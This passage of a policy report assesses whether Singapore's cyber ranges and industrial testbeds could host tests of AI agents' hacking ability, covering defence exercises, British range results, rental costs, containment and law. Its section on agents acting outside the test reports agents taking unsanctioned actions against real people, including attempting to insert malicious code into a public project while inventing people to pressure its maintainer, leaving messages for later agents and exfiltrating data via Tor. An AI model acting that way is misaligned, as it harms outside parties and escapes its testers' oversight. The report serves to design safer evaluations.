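CSA and the Government Technology Agency (GovTech) have more security experience. AI Verify Foundation credits both with developing and running AI tests for government agencies, but it does so in naming them as contributors to guidance on testing applications, which is a different task from measuring how well an AI can attack. CSA, GovTech and Singapore AISI do not appear to have published intrusion tests of their own, though they may have run some privately.

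Singapore AISI's experience would still help with an international intrusion test. The institute has had to agree on common tasks with other governments, find out why their results differed and check AI judges against people. The test would also need specialists who can build a realistic network, keep an attacker inside it and recognise an attack on a controller. Singapore has such people at iTrust, NCL, CSA and DIS, but Singapore AISI's account of its work does not mention any joint testing with them.

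## AI in the ranges and exercises, 2025 and 2026

The agencies that run Singapore's cyber exercises used AI to help human planners design attacks in 2025, and used AI agents to attack the defenders in 2026. The military and CSA led this work. IMDA was one of the 33 outside organisations that took part in the 2025 exercise, but Singapore AISI does not appear among them.

### An AI tool helps to plan CIDeX 2025

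The fourth CIDeX ran from 11 to 14 November 2025 at the Singapore Institute of Technology. MINDEF's *AI-Enabled Capabilities and Collaboration with Industry Elevate Defence of Critical Infrastructure* (2025) reports that more than 250 people from DIS, CSA and 33 other organisations attended. For the first time, all 11 CII sectors took part. Judging by their main business, seven of the 33 organisations came from the energy sector, while healthcare and water had one each.

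The attackers were still people, from DIS, CSA, the Defence Science and Technology Agency, GovTech, IMDA and the Land Transport Authority. They attacked both office networks and testbeds, and their aims included compromising a 5G network and disrupting power supply and rail operations. The 5G scenario was topical because the hacking group UNC3886 had targeted Singapore's four major telecommunications operators that year. The government contained that intrusion without disruption to services, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CSA's Initiatives to Strengthen Singapore's Cyber Defences Amid an AI-Driven Threat Landscape* (2026). SUTD's *Cyber-Defence Exercise Incorporates Real Combat Intelligence for Realistic Training* (2025) reports that the organisers used intelligence from real cyber operations in the exercise, but MINDEF did not link the 5G scenario to UNC3886.

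A new tool, built by CyTEC, suggested attack paths, which are chains of steps that lead from an attacker's first foothold to a goal. For example, an attacker who wants to reach a railway's signal controllers could get into the office network through a phishing email or a flaw in the company's website, then move to a maintenance computer with a stolen password or through a shared folder. Two ways in and two ways onward already make four paths. A network of 1,000 machines has far too many paths for planners to list by hand, and they may keep returning to the ones they know from earlier exercises.

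The planning team built on and refined the tool's suggestions, but MINDEF does not describe that work. A suggested attack path is only the outline of an exercise. Someone has to check that each step works on the actual machines and that the staff can undo any damage to a testbed. The attack also has to leave enough traces for a blue team to find, or the defenders will learn little.

The tool is therefore weak evidence of how well AI can attack. Suggesting that an intruder might steal a maintenance password is much easier than finding the password, noticing that it has expired and looking for another way in. MINDEF has not named the model behind the tool or published how many of its suggestions the planners used. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell whether the tool changed the scenarios much or mostly proposed what experienced planners would have thought of anyway.

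Companies also contributed to the scenarios, including Singtel, Google Cloud, Amazon's cloud business AWS and the industrial security firm Dragos. Singtel was also listed as a participant, as were GovTech, IMDA and the Land Transport Authority, which supplied attackers. This overlap does no harm in training, and a telecommunications company is likely to know which attacks on its network are realistic. The overlap would be a problem in a test of capability, because defenders might learn about the planned attacks from colleagues.

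The defenders also had outside help. Quek (2025), in *AI Joins the Fight in National Cyber Defence Exercise*, mentions a reservist major who mentored the DIS blue team, and the companies helped teach the six-day course before the exercise.

### The SAF Digital Range

MINDEF presented the planning tool as an early part of the SAF Digital Range, which it announced on 27 February 2026. The armed forces will use the range to train and experiment with new technologies, both alone and with civilian agencies. MINDEF said the first phase would begin operating in 2026 with an upgraded CyTEC. With the upgrade, "Evaluation" in the centre's name became "Experimentation".

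The upgraded centre is meant to reproduce real networks more closely and use AI to run more sophisticated scenarios on a large scale. MINDEF expects this to allow more complex joint work with government agencies, CII owners and commercial companies. The centre will also be able to connect remotely with overseas partners for multinational cyber defence exercises. The announcement does not give the range's size or cost, or specify which parts of running a scenario the AI will handle.

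CyTEC has also experimented with AI agents that help defenders with digital forensics. After a break-in, investigators have to search logs, disk images and network traffic for the few traces the attacker left. The agents look for anomalies, help to analyse the evidence and automate repetitive steps. MINDEF aims to free its defenders for threat hunting, searching a network for intruders who have not set off an alarm.

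The ministry has published no error rates for these agents. An agent that misses the first infected computer may leave the attacker a way back in after the defenders clean up the others, and one that flags hundreds of harmless files creates more work than it saves. NCL's railway recordings would be suitable for measuring both kinds of error, since the researchers who planted the traces know where they are. CyTEC could count how many of the 29 or more indicators from the first railway attack an agent found and how many false leads it produced, provided the agent's model had not been trained on the published answers.

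### The warnings of 2026

Between the two exercises, Singapore's government came to treat AI-enabled attacks as a pressing problem. In May 2026, a month after British testers published their results on Claude Mythos Preview, the Commissioner of Cybersecurity wrote an open letter to all CII owners about what the most advanced AI models meant for their security. CSA gave a fuller warning on 30 June, saying that agents could automate much of an attack, which would help less skilled attackers and shorten attacks from days to hours.

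The agency cited Mythos as an example of how AI can speed up finding security flaws and writing programs that exploit them. Its second example was OpenClaw, an open-source agent that has legitimate uses but that attackers had turned against companies' systems for building and releasing software. The second case matters for any policy aimed at AI developers, because nobody can withdraw an open-source tool once people have copied it.

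David Koh, CSA's outgoing chief executive, summed up the response as "lock down, find first, and fix fast". He wanted owners to tighten their systems, look for weaknesses before attackers do and fix them quickly, in a continuous cycle rather than through occasional checks. This is hard for industrial plants. An office can often install an update overnight, but a water utility may have to stop a pump or wait for planned maintenance before changing a PLC's software.

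New obligations for CII owners followed the same reasoning. By the end of 2027, they must all obtain the Cyber Trust mark, a CSA certificate that covers the wider company, not only its designated systems. In July, the government made board members accountable and promised a binding code on cloud services for later in 2026. Lee reported that owners that use the cloud will have to ensure their providers have adequate safeguards.

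On 13 October, Senior Minister K Shanmugam, who coordinates national security, launched the national Cybersecurity Strategy 2026. The government intends to use the "best available" AI models for defence and to act as fast as attackers do, according to CNA's *New Singapore cybersecurity strategy to tap 'best available' AI models* (2026). CNA reported that the task force on AI-enabled threats followed the next day.

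The strategy makes Singapore depend on the foreign companies that develop the strongest models. Shanmugam said that Singapore and several other countries had asked these companies for more transparency and cooperation, and AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026) adds that the government wanted early warning of threats. CNA's *Singapore asks major tech firms for full transparency, quicker information-sharing* (2026) quotes him as saying that the companies had generally shown "an attitude of cooperation", but this is much weaker than a duty to report.

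The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) and Google also held a tabletop exercise on AI agents that week. Participants in a tabletop exercise talk through a scenario and decide what they would do, without attacking any machines. According to CSA's *Press Releases*, policymakers, infrastructure leaders and AI safety experts discussed the risks of autonomous agents, system-level safeguards and opportunities for international cooperation. Such a discussion can reveal that nobody knows who has the authority to disconnect a power plant, but not how long an agent would take to reach the plant's controllers.

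### Ministers on agents that act unsupervised

Parliament had taken up the subject a week earlier, after an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government system. AsiaOne's *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'* (2026) reports that at least three members filed questions about how the government assessed such risks. Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, replied on 6 October that no Singaporean government agency had received a report of a cyberattack by an unsupervised AI agent.

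Her answer covers only reports to government agencies, and victims often cannot tell who or what is behind an attack. A compromised server's logs record the commands run there, but a person, a script and an AI agent can all run the same commands. Speed may offer a clue, though ordinary scripts also run quickly.

Tan Kiat How, the senior minister of state in the same ministry, told members the next day that the risks from autonomous systems were "extensions of existing challenges". The government was reviewing its rules to account for agents that act more independently. It was also running trials to build its own expertise and learn to use agents responsibly. It is unclear from this description whether any of the trials involve attacks on a range.

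One member, Alex Yam, asked whether AI developers had to notify the authorities promptly of incidents. OpenAI had discovered the Australian breach in August and told the authorities there only weeks later. Tan welcomed companies that took responsibility but did not point to any duty to notify. He argued that Singapore could not rely on being told, because attackers can adapt publicly available models without the developers knowing. He said owners of critical infrastructure therefore had to protect themselves, partly by using AI to find their own weaknesses sooner.

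Tan's argument is also a reason to test agents in Singapore. A utility may learn from a developer's warning that a model is dangerous in general, but to find out whether its own alarms would catch the model, it needs to test an attack on a network like its own.

### How strong was the local evidence?

Singapore's statistics for 2025, before Mythos, give only limited support to the idea that AI was already driving a wave of attacks. Organisations and individuals reported about 4,800 phishing attempts to CSA, 21 per cent fewer than in 2024. Ransomware cases rose from 159 to 165. CSA detected 284,300 infected systems, more than twice as many as in 2024, but attributed the increase partly to better detection.

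On 13 November 2026, CSA announced that the monthly average of reported incidents since September was three times that for January to August. According to Xinhua's *Singapore sees reported cyber incidents triple since September* (2026), the agency saw no coordinated campaign against Singapore and described the incidents as part of a global rise in opportunistic attacks. It did not attribute the increase to AI, but warned that AI could speed up the discovery and exploitation of flaws, leaving organisations less time to fix them.

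Some of the increase may also come from better reporting. CSA opened a helpline for affected organisations on 14 October, in the middle of the period, and months of public warnings may have made companies more willing to report attacks. Better reporting alone probably does not explain a threefold rise. But the published total does not separate AI-assisted attacks from others, so it cannot show how much AI contributed.

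So the government was preparing largely for what it expected agents to do soon. British range tests were better evidence for that expectation than any count of incidents in Singapore, because the tests had measured what the models could do.

### Hundreds of agents in CIDeX 2026

The armed forces' DIS launched a training command in early November 2026. The head of its development office said training has to keep changing because threats may now differ so much from past ones, according to CNA's *SAF's Digital and Intelligence Service launches new training command* (2026). About two weeks later, CIDeX put AI agents on the attacking side.

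The public account of that exercise is very short. On 19 November Kong reported that the defenders had faced hundreds of AI agents that could take over a "simulated computer network" within hours. The exercise also featured AI tools that help defenders prepare for attacks on essential services. MINDEF issued a detailed release on the second day of the 2025 exercise, but neither MINDEF nor CSA appears to have issued one in 2026. In early December the newest press release on CSA's list was its 13 November statement on the rise in incidents.

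Kong's report shows that the organisers could assemble a large group of agents and thought them dangerous enough to train against, but not that the agents beat the defenders. The phrase "capable of taking control" could refer to a rehearsal on an undefended network or to attacks that blue teams were trying to stop. The difference is large, because a defender who notices the first stolen password can change it and force the attacker to start again.

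The number of agents is hard to interpret too. If they worked separately, numbers alone could make a weak attacker look strong. Suppose that each agent had a 1 per cent chance of taking over the network and that 300 of them tried independently. The chance that at least one would succeed is:

*1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95*

A group with a 95 per cent chance of success could therefore consist of agents that almost always fail. Its real chance would probably be lower, because copies of the same model tend to get stuck in the same places. If the agents instead worked as a team, with some mapping the network while others tried passwords, the total would reflect how the organisers had divided the work more than the number of attempts.

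A large group of agents sets off more alarms than a single skilled intruder, so it is easier to notice, but the defenders have to work out which alarms matter. Blocking one infected machine may achieve little if fifty other agents are still active. Fixing the flaw they all rely on would stop many of them at once.

It is also not public how much the agents decided for themselves. The possibilities range from people planning the attack, as they did in 2025, and using agents to carry out individual steps, to someone giving the agents a goal and leaving them alone. The agents' performance would also depend on the models they used. Commercial models often refuse to help with an attack unless their developer has relaxed the safeguards, so agents built on them might perform worse than the same models would in a British test. Organisers could avoid most refusals by using openly available models,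 but those might be less capable attackers.

The "simulated computer network" was probably a set of virtual machines, like the office networks in earlier editions. Kong does not mention agents reaching a water plant, a power grid or any other industrial testbed. Taking over an office network is a serious achievement and often the first half of an attack on a plant, but an agent that has done so may still be unable to work out how to disrupt the plant's equipment.

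### What attacks within hours mean for defenders

The speed is the most informative detail, and it matches CSA's warning in June. In a hypothetical six-step attack, humans who need four hours per step take 24 hours, while agents that need 20 minutes per step take two. If the blue team needs three hours from the start of the attack to confirm the first alarm and disconnect the affected machine, it catches the humans during their first step but reaches the agents an hour after they have finished.

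These times are invented, but they show why practice against human attackers may not prepare a team for agents. A team can respond as quickly as it did the year before and still lose. It has to respond faster, for example by deciding in advance which machines it may disconnect without asking a manager, or by letting software isolate them automatically. Automatic isolation is risky in a plant because a false alarm that cuts off a PLC could interrupt the water supply.

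AI agents cannot speed up the physical process. The SWaT tank that took 21 minutes to overflow in the earlier example would take just as long if an AI model sent the commands. Defenders of a water plant may therefore have some time to respond after an agent reaches the controllers, if they monitor the water as well as the network. An attack on a power grid leaves them much less time because a circuit breaker opens almost at once.

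The organisers could publish much more about CIDeX 2026 without exposing any company. They could report how often the agents reached their goal on an undefended copy of the network and against the blue teams, and how much help the agents had from people. None of these figures would identify a real system or a slow defender. The exercise is good evidence that Singapore can stage an attack by AI agents, but without such figures it is hard to judge how well those agents perform.

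## Whether the facilities meet the technical needs of AI intrusion tests

The best public example of how to run such a test comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which has reported results from three ranges in 2026. Its work shows what a range has to provide and how quickly AI models become too capable for a range to be a useful test.

### How quickly models mastered the British ranges

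UK AISI began with The Last Ones (the 32-step corporate network) and Cooling Tower (a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system). *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports early results that now look dated. With a limit of 10 million tokens, the best model averaged 9.8 steps on The Last Ones, and the best single run completed 22. On Cooling Tower, the newest models tested averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps.

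The token limit held the models back, and AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* concludes that testers need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. At 100 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps on The Last Ones. Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in April. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to do so, completing it in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, but it did not finish Cooling Tower.

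The AI Security Institute reported in May that the newer version of Mythos Preview that completed Cooling Tower also finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. The institute's results for Cooling Tower, the industrial range, appear to be the latest published, but they are seven months old. The models that have since solved Zero Energy would probably do better.

UK AISI built Zero Energy to be much harder. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the range as an imitation of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The agent starts on a machine with network access but no password, and has to obtain the stored, scrambled password of the research systems' administrator. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 to do this, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429.

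The range had automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI model responded to the attack. A misconfigured router also made the attack easier by letting the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The task was still hard, since the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Eight months passed between the first completion of The Last Ones and the report on Zero Energy. Any range Singapore offered would probably become outdated just as quickly, so how easily a harder version can be built matters more than how difficult the current one is.

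### What a fair test needs

Every attempt has to start from the same state, with nothing left from earlier attempts. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by building on another model's earlier work on the target. If one agent saves a stolen password in a file and the next agent finds it, the second will seem more capable than it is. Restoring the machines may not be enough if the agents can reach the internet. In a British test in July 2026, an agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them.

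Testers also need many attempts, and therefore many copies of the range. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which presents an open set of ranges for testing AI attackers, reports large differences between runs of the same system. Even ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a system's success rate. One version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, and the other in six. If both had a true success rate of 45 per cent, a gap of three or more would still occur about a quarter of the time.

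Running attempts one after another may take too long to influence a developer's decision about releasing a model. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a speaker from the institute explains that it often gets access to a new model only for a short period before its release.

Scoring milestones gets more information from each attempt. If UK AISI had counted only completed attacks, every model would have scored zero on Cooling Tower in early 2026, and the scores would not have distinguished a model that completed one step from a model that completed none. The milestones also have to be reachable. Inspect Cyber, UK AISI's software for running these tests, encourages researchers to verify that a task has a solution and helps them produce variants of it.

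Full logging means recording the agent's commands, the network traffic and, on an industrial range, the state of the physical process, all timestamped by the same clock. If a score shows that an agent stopped at step 11, the log shows whether it failed to find a password, ran out of tokens or reached a broken server. Testers should keep the log where the agent can't reach it, because an agent that gains administrator access can delete records stored inside the range.

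AI attackers succeed much less often against active defenders, which the early British ranges lacked. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges (2026)* tested AI attackers on several platforms, first against passive networks and then against networks defended by AI agents. The attackers' success rates fell from 41–100 per cent to 0–55 per cent. In a military scenario, the defending agent kept the attacker out of all 15 machines. In a business network, it tripled the time the attacker needed and cut the number of compromised machines by 45 per cent, but did not stop the attack.

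Testers can also restore an AI defender to the same state before each attempt, whereas the human blue team in an exercise such as CIDeX remembers the last attack. They would still need some runs against people to learn whether the AI defender is a fair substitute, since a human team may notice different things and will work at a different speed.

Finally, the task must not be in the model's training data. Testers could alter a published range such as SWaT, but an agent with internet access could still look up the original documentation.

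### When agents act outside the test

UK AISI's July 2026 test went wrong even though it stayed isolated from the institute's own systems. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge across seven models and two ranges. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

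In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

UK AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools, so they had not broken out of anything. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the rules. UK AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, though some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. Checking that a task has a solution is therefore a safety measure as well as a way to keep scoring fair.

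The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. UK AISI noticed them when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. They had no dedicated monitoring of the test itself, and such monitoring might have caught the agents days earlier.

Other tests reached real systems by mistake. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models access to the internet. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

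UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and had resumed most testing by 1 October. By then it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It advises testers to limit an agent's permissions, give it passwords that expire quickly, and rehearse an emergency shutdown.

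Testers can take these precautions without cutting off the model completely. The strongest commercial models run on their developers' servers, so a program outside the range has to send each model the results of its commands and receive its next commands. That program needs a connection to the developer, but the machine that runs the commands does not, and testers can load its tools before the test starts.

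Tests on a physical plant need another kind of containment, because an AI agent can damage equipment without leaving the network. The safeguards in iTrust's contests may not be enough, because an agent may ignore the rule against irreversible attacks and a judge may be too slow to stop it. It is safer to fit limits that the agent cannot change from the network, such as an overflow drain or a hard-wired pressure switch that stops a pump.

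### How the Singaporean facilities compare

None of the three main facilities clearly meets every requirement, and too little is public about CyTEC to judge most of its technical features.

| Requirement | SUTD plants | NCL | CyTEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical resets | Partly: staff restore the controllers, and the water has to settle | Yes for the machines; random events also need fixing | Unknown |
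| Many parallel copies | No: one of each plant | Probably: more than 300 servers | Unknown |
| Full logging | Yes in past contests: network traffic, attackers' actions and plant readings | Mostly: the railway data cover disks, memory, traffic and logs, but have no table of the physical process | Unknown |
| Scored milestones | Partly: judges have scored single attacks | Partly: the railway attacks have defined steps but no known scoring | Unknown |
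| Active defenders | Yes, in exercises | Yes, when it hosted the office network for CIDeX | People train there to defend networks; availability for tests unknown |
| Tasks absent from training data | No for SWaT as published; testers could alter its control rules | No for the published railway attacks; users can build new networks | Unknown |
| Containment of AI agents | Unknown | Unknown | Separate from the armed forces' operational networks; other connections unknown |

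The unknowns matter most in the last row of the table. All three facilities were built to contain attacks by people or scripted malware, and their safe use for that purpose is only weak evidence that they could contain an AI agent. UK AISI's agents found a way onto the internet and used it, whereas a human contestant would normally report or ignore one.

NCL could probably hold enough copies of a test network. Thirty networks the size of The Last Ones, with about 20 machines each, would need 600 virtual machines, or two on each of NCL's 300 servers. That is a light load, although memory could be a constraint if the virtual machines were large Windows servers. This arrangement would use the whole cluster, so other researchers could not use it during the test.

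Foreign testers can already get emulated office networks elsewhere, however. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios and the ability to run many ranges at once, and the company helped build Zero Energy. SpecterOps is selling a product, so its claims about quality deserve some caution, but UK AISI's use of its ranges is good evidence that they work. NCL's capacity alone would give a foreign government little reason to come to Singapore, but the plants and people with practice in defending them are harder to find elsewhere.

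### Renting a plant

SUTD rents out its testbeds, and iTrust says that universities, companies and government agencies can use them for research, training, technology testing and exercises. iTrust's *Rental costs of the testbeds and training platforms* gives these on-site rates from 16 July 2025, in Singapore dollars before the 9 per cent goods and services tax:

| User | SWaT | WaDi | EPIC | Internet of Things testbed | MariOT | Training skid |
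|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | 445 | 349 | 568 | 208 | 892 | 145 |
| Industry collaborators | 411 | 323 | 524 | 192 | 823 | 134 |
| Research and education institutes, government agencies | 377 | 296 | 481 | 176 | 754 | 122 |
| SUTD | 343 | 269 | 437 | 160 | 686 | 111 |

The price list gives no unit of time, so S$377 could buy an hour or a day on SWaT. A long test would be much more expensive if the rate is hourly. The list also doesn't specify whether a foreign government agency would pay the same rate as a Singaporean one.

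On-site users must book at least two days ahead. iTrust's *Remote access* sets a two-week notice period for remote users and a 20 per cent surcharge. Remote users can reach SWaT, WaDi and EPIC during Singapore's office hours, over an encrypted connection to the plant's operational network. If those hours are nine to five, a tester supervising from London in winter would work from 1 a.m. to 9 a.m.

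The remote connection also gives users access to the controllers and operator screens, so an agent using it would skip the difficult step of getting through an office network. The test would measure whether the agent could manipulate a plant after being given access to these systems.

### Thirty attempts on one plant

Consider a test of three models with ten attempts each on SWaT. Each attempt lasts five hours, the length of a slot in iTrust's 2021 contest. Resetting the plant takes another three. That allows about two hours for the water to settle, as it needed after one short attack in 2015, and an hour for staff to restore the controllers, which is a guess. One attempt then fills an eight-hour working day:

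*3 models × 10 attempts × 8 hours = 240 hours = 30 working days*

A test that began on a Monday would end on the Friday of the sixth week, taking 40 calendar days including the first and last. This assumes no public holidays, faulty sensors or repeated attempts. Thirty emulated copies started together would finish in five hours.

Five hours may be too short for a strong agent, given how long the OpenAI models needed on Zero Energy. The next table repeats the calculation with their median times, assuming that each attempt starts in the morning and that staff can pause the agent and the plant overnight. The costs are for SWaT at the government rate, about S$493 per unit of time including the remote surcharge and tax.

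| Length of each run | Calendar days on one plant | Time on 30 emulated copies | Rent if the rate is per day | Rent if the rate is per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 40 | 5 hours | S$15,000 | S$118,000 |
| 15.4 hours | 124 | 15.4 hours | S$44,000 | S$355,000 |
| 42.6 hours | 250 | 42.6 hours | S$89,000 | S$710,000 |

At the longest run time, the test would take more than eight months, and newer models would replace the ones being tested before it ended. The first top-scoring models on The Last Ones were replaced in far less time.

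The assumption about overnight pauses is generous. Testers can pause the agent and a virtual machine, but not the physical processes in a water plant. The water chemistry can drift, and a tank may be at an unsafe level when the staff go home. Running the plant continuously would avoid this problem and cut the time for the 30 five-hour attempts from 40 days to ten, and for the 15.4-hour attempts from 124 days to 23. iTrust ran SWaT without a break for 11 days in 2015, so the plant can run continuously, but the testers would need engineers on site at night and an exception to the office-hours rule.

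Renting more of the plants raises the price faster than the number of attempts. A test of how an attack spreads from EPIC to both water plants would occupy all three, at a combined rate of about S$1,509 per unit of rental time, including the surcharge and tax. Thirty one-day attempts would cost about S$45,000 if that rate is daily, or S$362,000 if it is hourly and each day is eight hours.

Running the models would be cheap by comparison. UK AISI paid $85 for a full run with Claude Opus 4.6, and at that price thirty runs would cost $2,550. The table leaves out some costs of the emulated copies, such as servers and the staff who build the network. A new scenario on the physical plant would need much of the same preparation.

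### Emulated runs first, then the plant

A mixed design would use each kind of facility for what it does well. The testers would run all 30 attempts on emulated copies, each with an office network and a software twin of the plant, and then try a few of the resulting attacks on the real plant.

Most of the parts needed for AI intrusion tests already exist. NCL can host office networks, and iTrust lists "Cyber Twins" among its research infrastructure. IPI Singapore (2024) advertises a platform that has emulated SWaT, does not depend on the physical plant and can be customised. It's unclear whether anyone has run 30 copies of such a twin at once.

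CIDeX showed in 2022 that virtual machines at NCL could provide access to SUTD's plants. Locked Shields, the NATO centre's exercise, has used a similar mix of virtual machines and physical equipment. According to the SANS Institute, the training company that built the exercise's industrial environment, it included nearly 70 physical control devices and 100 virtual machines. Both exercises were for people, so neither shows that this mix gives repeatable scores.

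In the physical stage, testers could replay an agent's recorded commands to check whether the software twin was accurate. For example, a command that overflowed the virtual tank should also overflow the real one. However, a replay can fail for trivial reasons, because a fixed script will not wait if a real valve opens slowly. The testers could instead start a fresh copy of the agent at the edge of the plant's network and let it work, to see whether it can adapt to noisy sensors and slow equipment, which the twin may not reproduce.

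Six physical attempts, two for each model, would take six working days under the five-hour assumption, or eight calendar days if they started on a Monday. Renting SWaT for them would cost about S$3,000 at a daily rate or S$24,000 at an hourly rate. Either way, that is a fifth of the cost of running all 30 attempts there.

At least two of those six should come from failed runs. Testers would naturally pick successful attacks, which would reveal only cases in which the twin was too easy. They would miss attacks that failed on the twin but would have worked on the plant, such as an agent's attempt to exploit a flaw in the manufacturer's own software that the virtual controller didn't contain.

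Such a small sample can reveal an inaccurate twin but can't give a precise success rate for the real plant. If 12 of 30 emulated attempts succeeded and three of four replays then worked on SWaT, the simplest estimate of the real rate would be 40 per cent times 75 per cent, or 30 per cent. But three successes in four replays are compatible with a true replay rate of about 19 to 99 per cent, which puts the real rate between about 8 and 40 per cent. That range doesn't account for uncertainty in the emulated result, or for attacks that failed in emulation but would have worked on the plant.

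The testers could still compare the three models on the emulated network, where every model faces the same conditions. They would use the plant to check whether the attacks move real water, and to correct the twin before the next test.

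## Who controls the facilities and whether foreign testers could use them

A foreign institute that wanted to run the mixed test would need permission from NUS to use the emulated networks and from SUTD to use the plants. It would also need the Ministry of Defence's consent if it wanted to use CyTEC.

### Owners and gatekeepers

SUTD and MINDEF jointly created iTrust. SUTD's *Established Temasek Laboratories and iTrust, Centre for Research in Cyber Security* (2012) dates the agreement to 7 May 2012. MINDEF was to draw on the university's technology and researchers, and students were to work on problems related to national defence. iTrust said in 2015 that a MINDEF grant had funded its start.

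Despite these origins, iTrust handles bookings itself. Its *Testbeds* page offers the plants to partners around the world and opens remote access to SWaT, WaDi and EPIC to all researchers, government organisations and companies. The page lists no nationality requirement and doesn't mention approval by the ministry, though iTrust may ask for more if a request is unusual. But Cyber5G is not on iTrust's price list.

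NCL accepts companies and students as well as academics, but it is unclear how it would handle a request from a foreign government. According to iTrust, it and NCL are "sister" centres that report to the same Governance Board, which encouraged them to connect their facilities for the first CIDeX. The same board could therefore support a test across both universities. The board's membership doesn't appear to be public. OpenGov Asia lists the National Security Coordination Centre and the Economic Development Board, alongside the ministries, as coordinators of the national research programme behind both centres.

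CyTEC is much more closed. A CyTEC job advertisement, *Analyst (IT Network)*, describes the range as a unit of DIS and restricts the post to Singaporean citizens. That rule applies to staff, not visitors, but it suggests that the armed forces consider detailed knowledge of the range sensitive.

| | SUTD plants | NCL | CyTEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | SUTD, through iTrust | NUS | The armed forces, through DIS |
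| Main funders | MINDEF, NRF, International Design Centre | NRF | Presumably MINDEF |
| Who approves users | iTrust | Presumably NCL | DIS or MINDEF |
| What has been public | Datasets and contest reports | Datasets and papers | No test results |
| Oversight | Governance Board shared with NCL | Governance Board shared with iTrust | DIS and MINDEF |

Neither university appears to have a public rule on who owns the results of an outside test or who may publish them. iTrust's dataset terms cover its own recordings, not the results of outside tests. A foreign tester would need a contract that settles both questions before the first run, because a host that dislikes the results has a reason to ask the tester not to publish them.

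### Authorisation, licences and export permits

Breaking into a computer in Singapore is lawful with the right person's consent. Section 2 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1993*, as published by Singapore Statutes Online, makes access unauthorised if a person is not entitled to control "access of the kind in question" and lacks consent from someone who is. A parallel rule covers modification, which includes any act that impairs a computer's normal operation.

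Permission to read SWaT's sensors does not include permission to rewrite a PLC, so SUTD's written permission would have to cover reading, changing and disrupting the equipment. NUS would also have to give written permission if the attack began in an NCL office network. Neither university can consent for anyone else. For example, SUTD has no authority over PUB's computers, even though WaDi can take in water from PUB's mains.

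An AI agent makes this harder because it may access systems its operators did not intend it to. The Act's definitions concern what a person does by causing a computer to perform a function and don't mention AI agents. If an agent on a Singaporean range attacked an outside website, a court might have to decide whether the people who started the agent had caused it to access the site, and what they had known. Their contract with SUTD would not help them much, since the website's owner had not agreed to the access.

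Foreign testers would face the same problem if they supervised the test from abroad. Section 13, quoted in Legal Wires' *Computer Misuse Act 1993*, applies the Act to people of any nationality. The Council of Europe's *Cybercrime policies/strategies* also describes the Act's extension to offences abroad that cause "serious harm" to Singapore, and an offence of obtaining programs, passwords or access codes usable for hacking. An attacking agent comes with many of these tools and credentials. The offence requires intent to commit or assist a computer crime, so an authorised test should fall outside it.

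The Cybersecurity Act probably matters less. Its duties for owners of critical information infrastructure apply only to designated systems, and a replica that supplies nobody is unlikely to be designated. The Act also requires licences for penetration testers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses. According to GoBusiness' *Penetration Testing Service Licence*, this includes freelancers and firms that support another provider.

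A foreign institute testing a model on SWaT would probably not need that licence. The definition of a cybersecurity service on Singapore Statutes Online covers only services provided for reward and mainly to protect someone else's computers. The institute would be paying SUTD, and its purpose would be to measure a model. A company paid by a Singaporean utility to attack the utility's network with AI agents would be much closer to the definition. Official backing would not excuse an offence under this Act either, because being a public officer or government contractor does not give a person immunity.

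Export controls depend on what crosses the border. Singapore Statutes Online's *Strategic Goods (Control)* defines technology to include software. Under Singapore Customs' *Strategic Goods Control Overview*, putting controlled technology on a computer in Singapore that someone abroad can access counts as a transfer, even if nobody sends a file.

The current control list took effect on 1 December 2025 and follows the European Union's list of dual-use items. Singapore Customs' *Frequently Asked Questions SGCO2025* explains that the EU list combines four international regimes, including the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use technology. Singapore's controls have been relevant to intrusion tools since an update aligned them with the EU's 2014 list (Conventus Law, 2015). The Wassenaar controls cover systems that create, deliver or command intrusion software, but generally exempt programs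 already in the public domain.

Most of an emulated range would probably need no permit, because it is made up of ordinary operating systems and programs with flaws in them. A private tool for controlling hacked machines might need one. A permit is therefore more likely to be needed if Singapore sends a range abroad with its attack tools than if a foreign model sends commands to one in Singapore. Testers would also have to check their logs before sharing them, since an agent might write such a tool during a run. Foreign partners could easily assume that an exemption in another country also applies in Singapore, which Singapore Customs lists as a common mistake.

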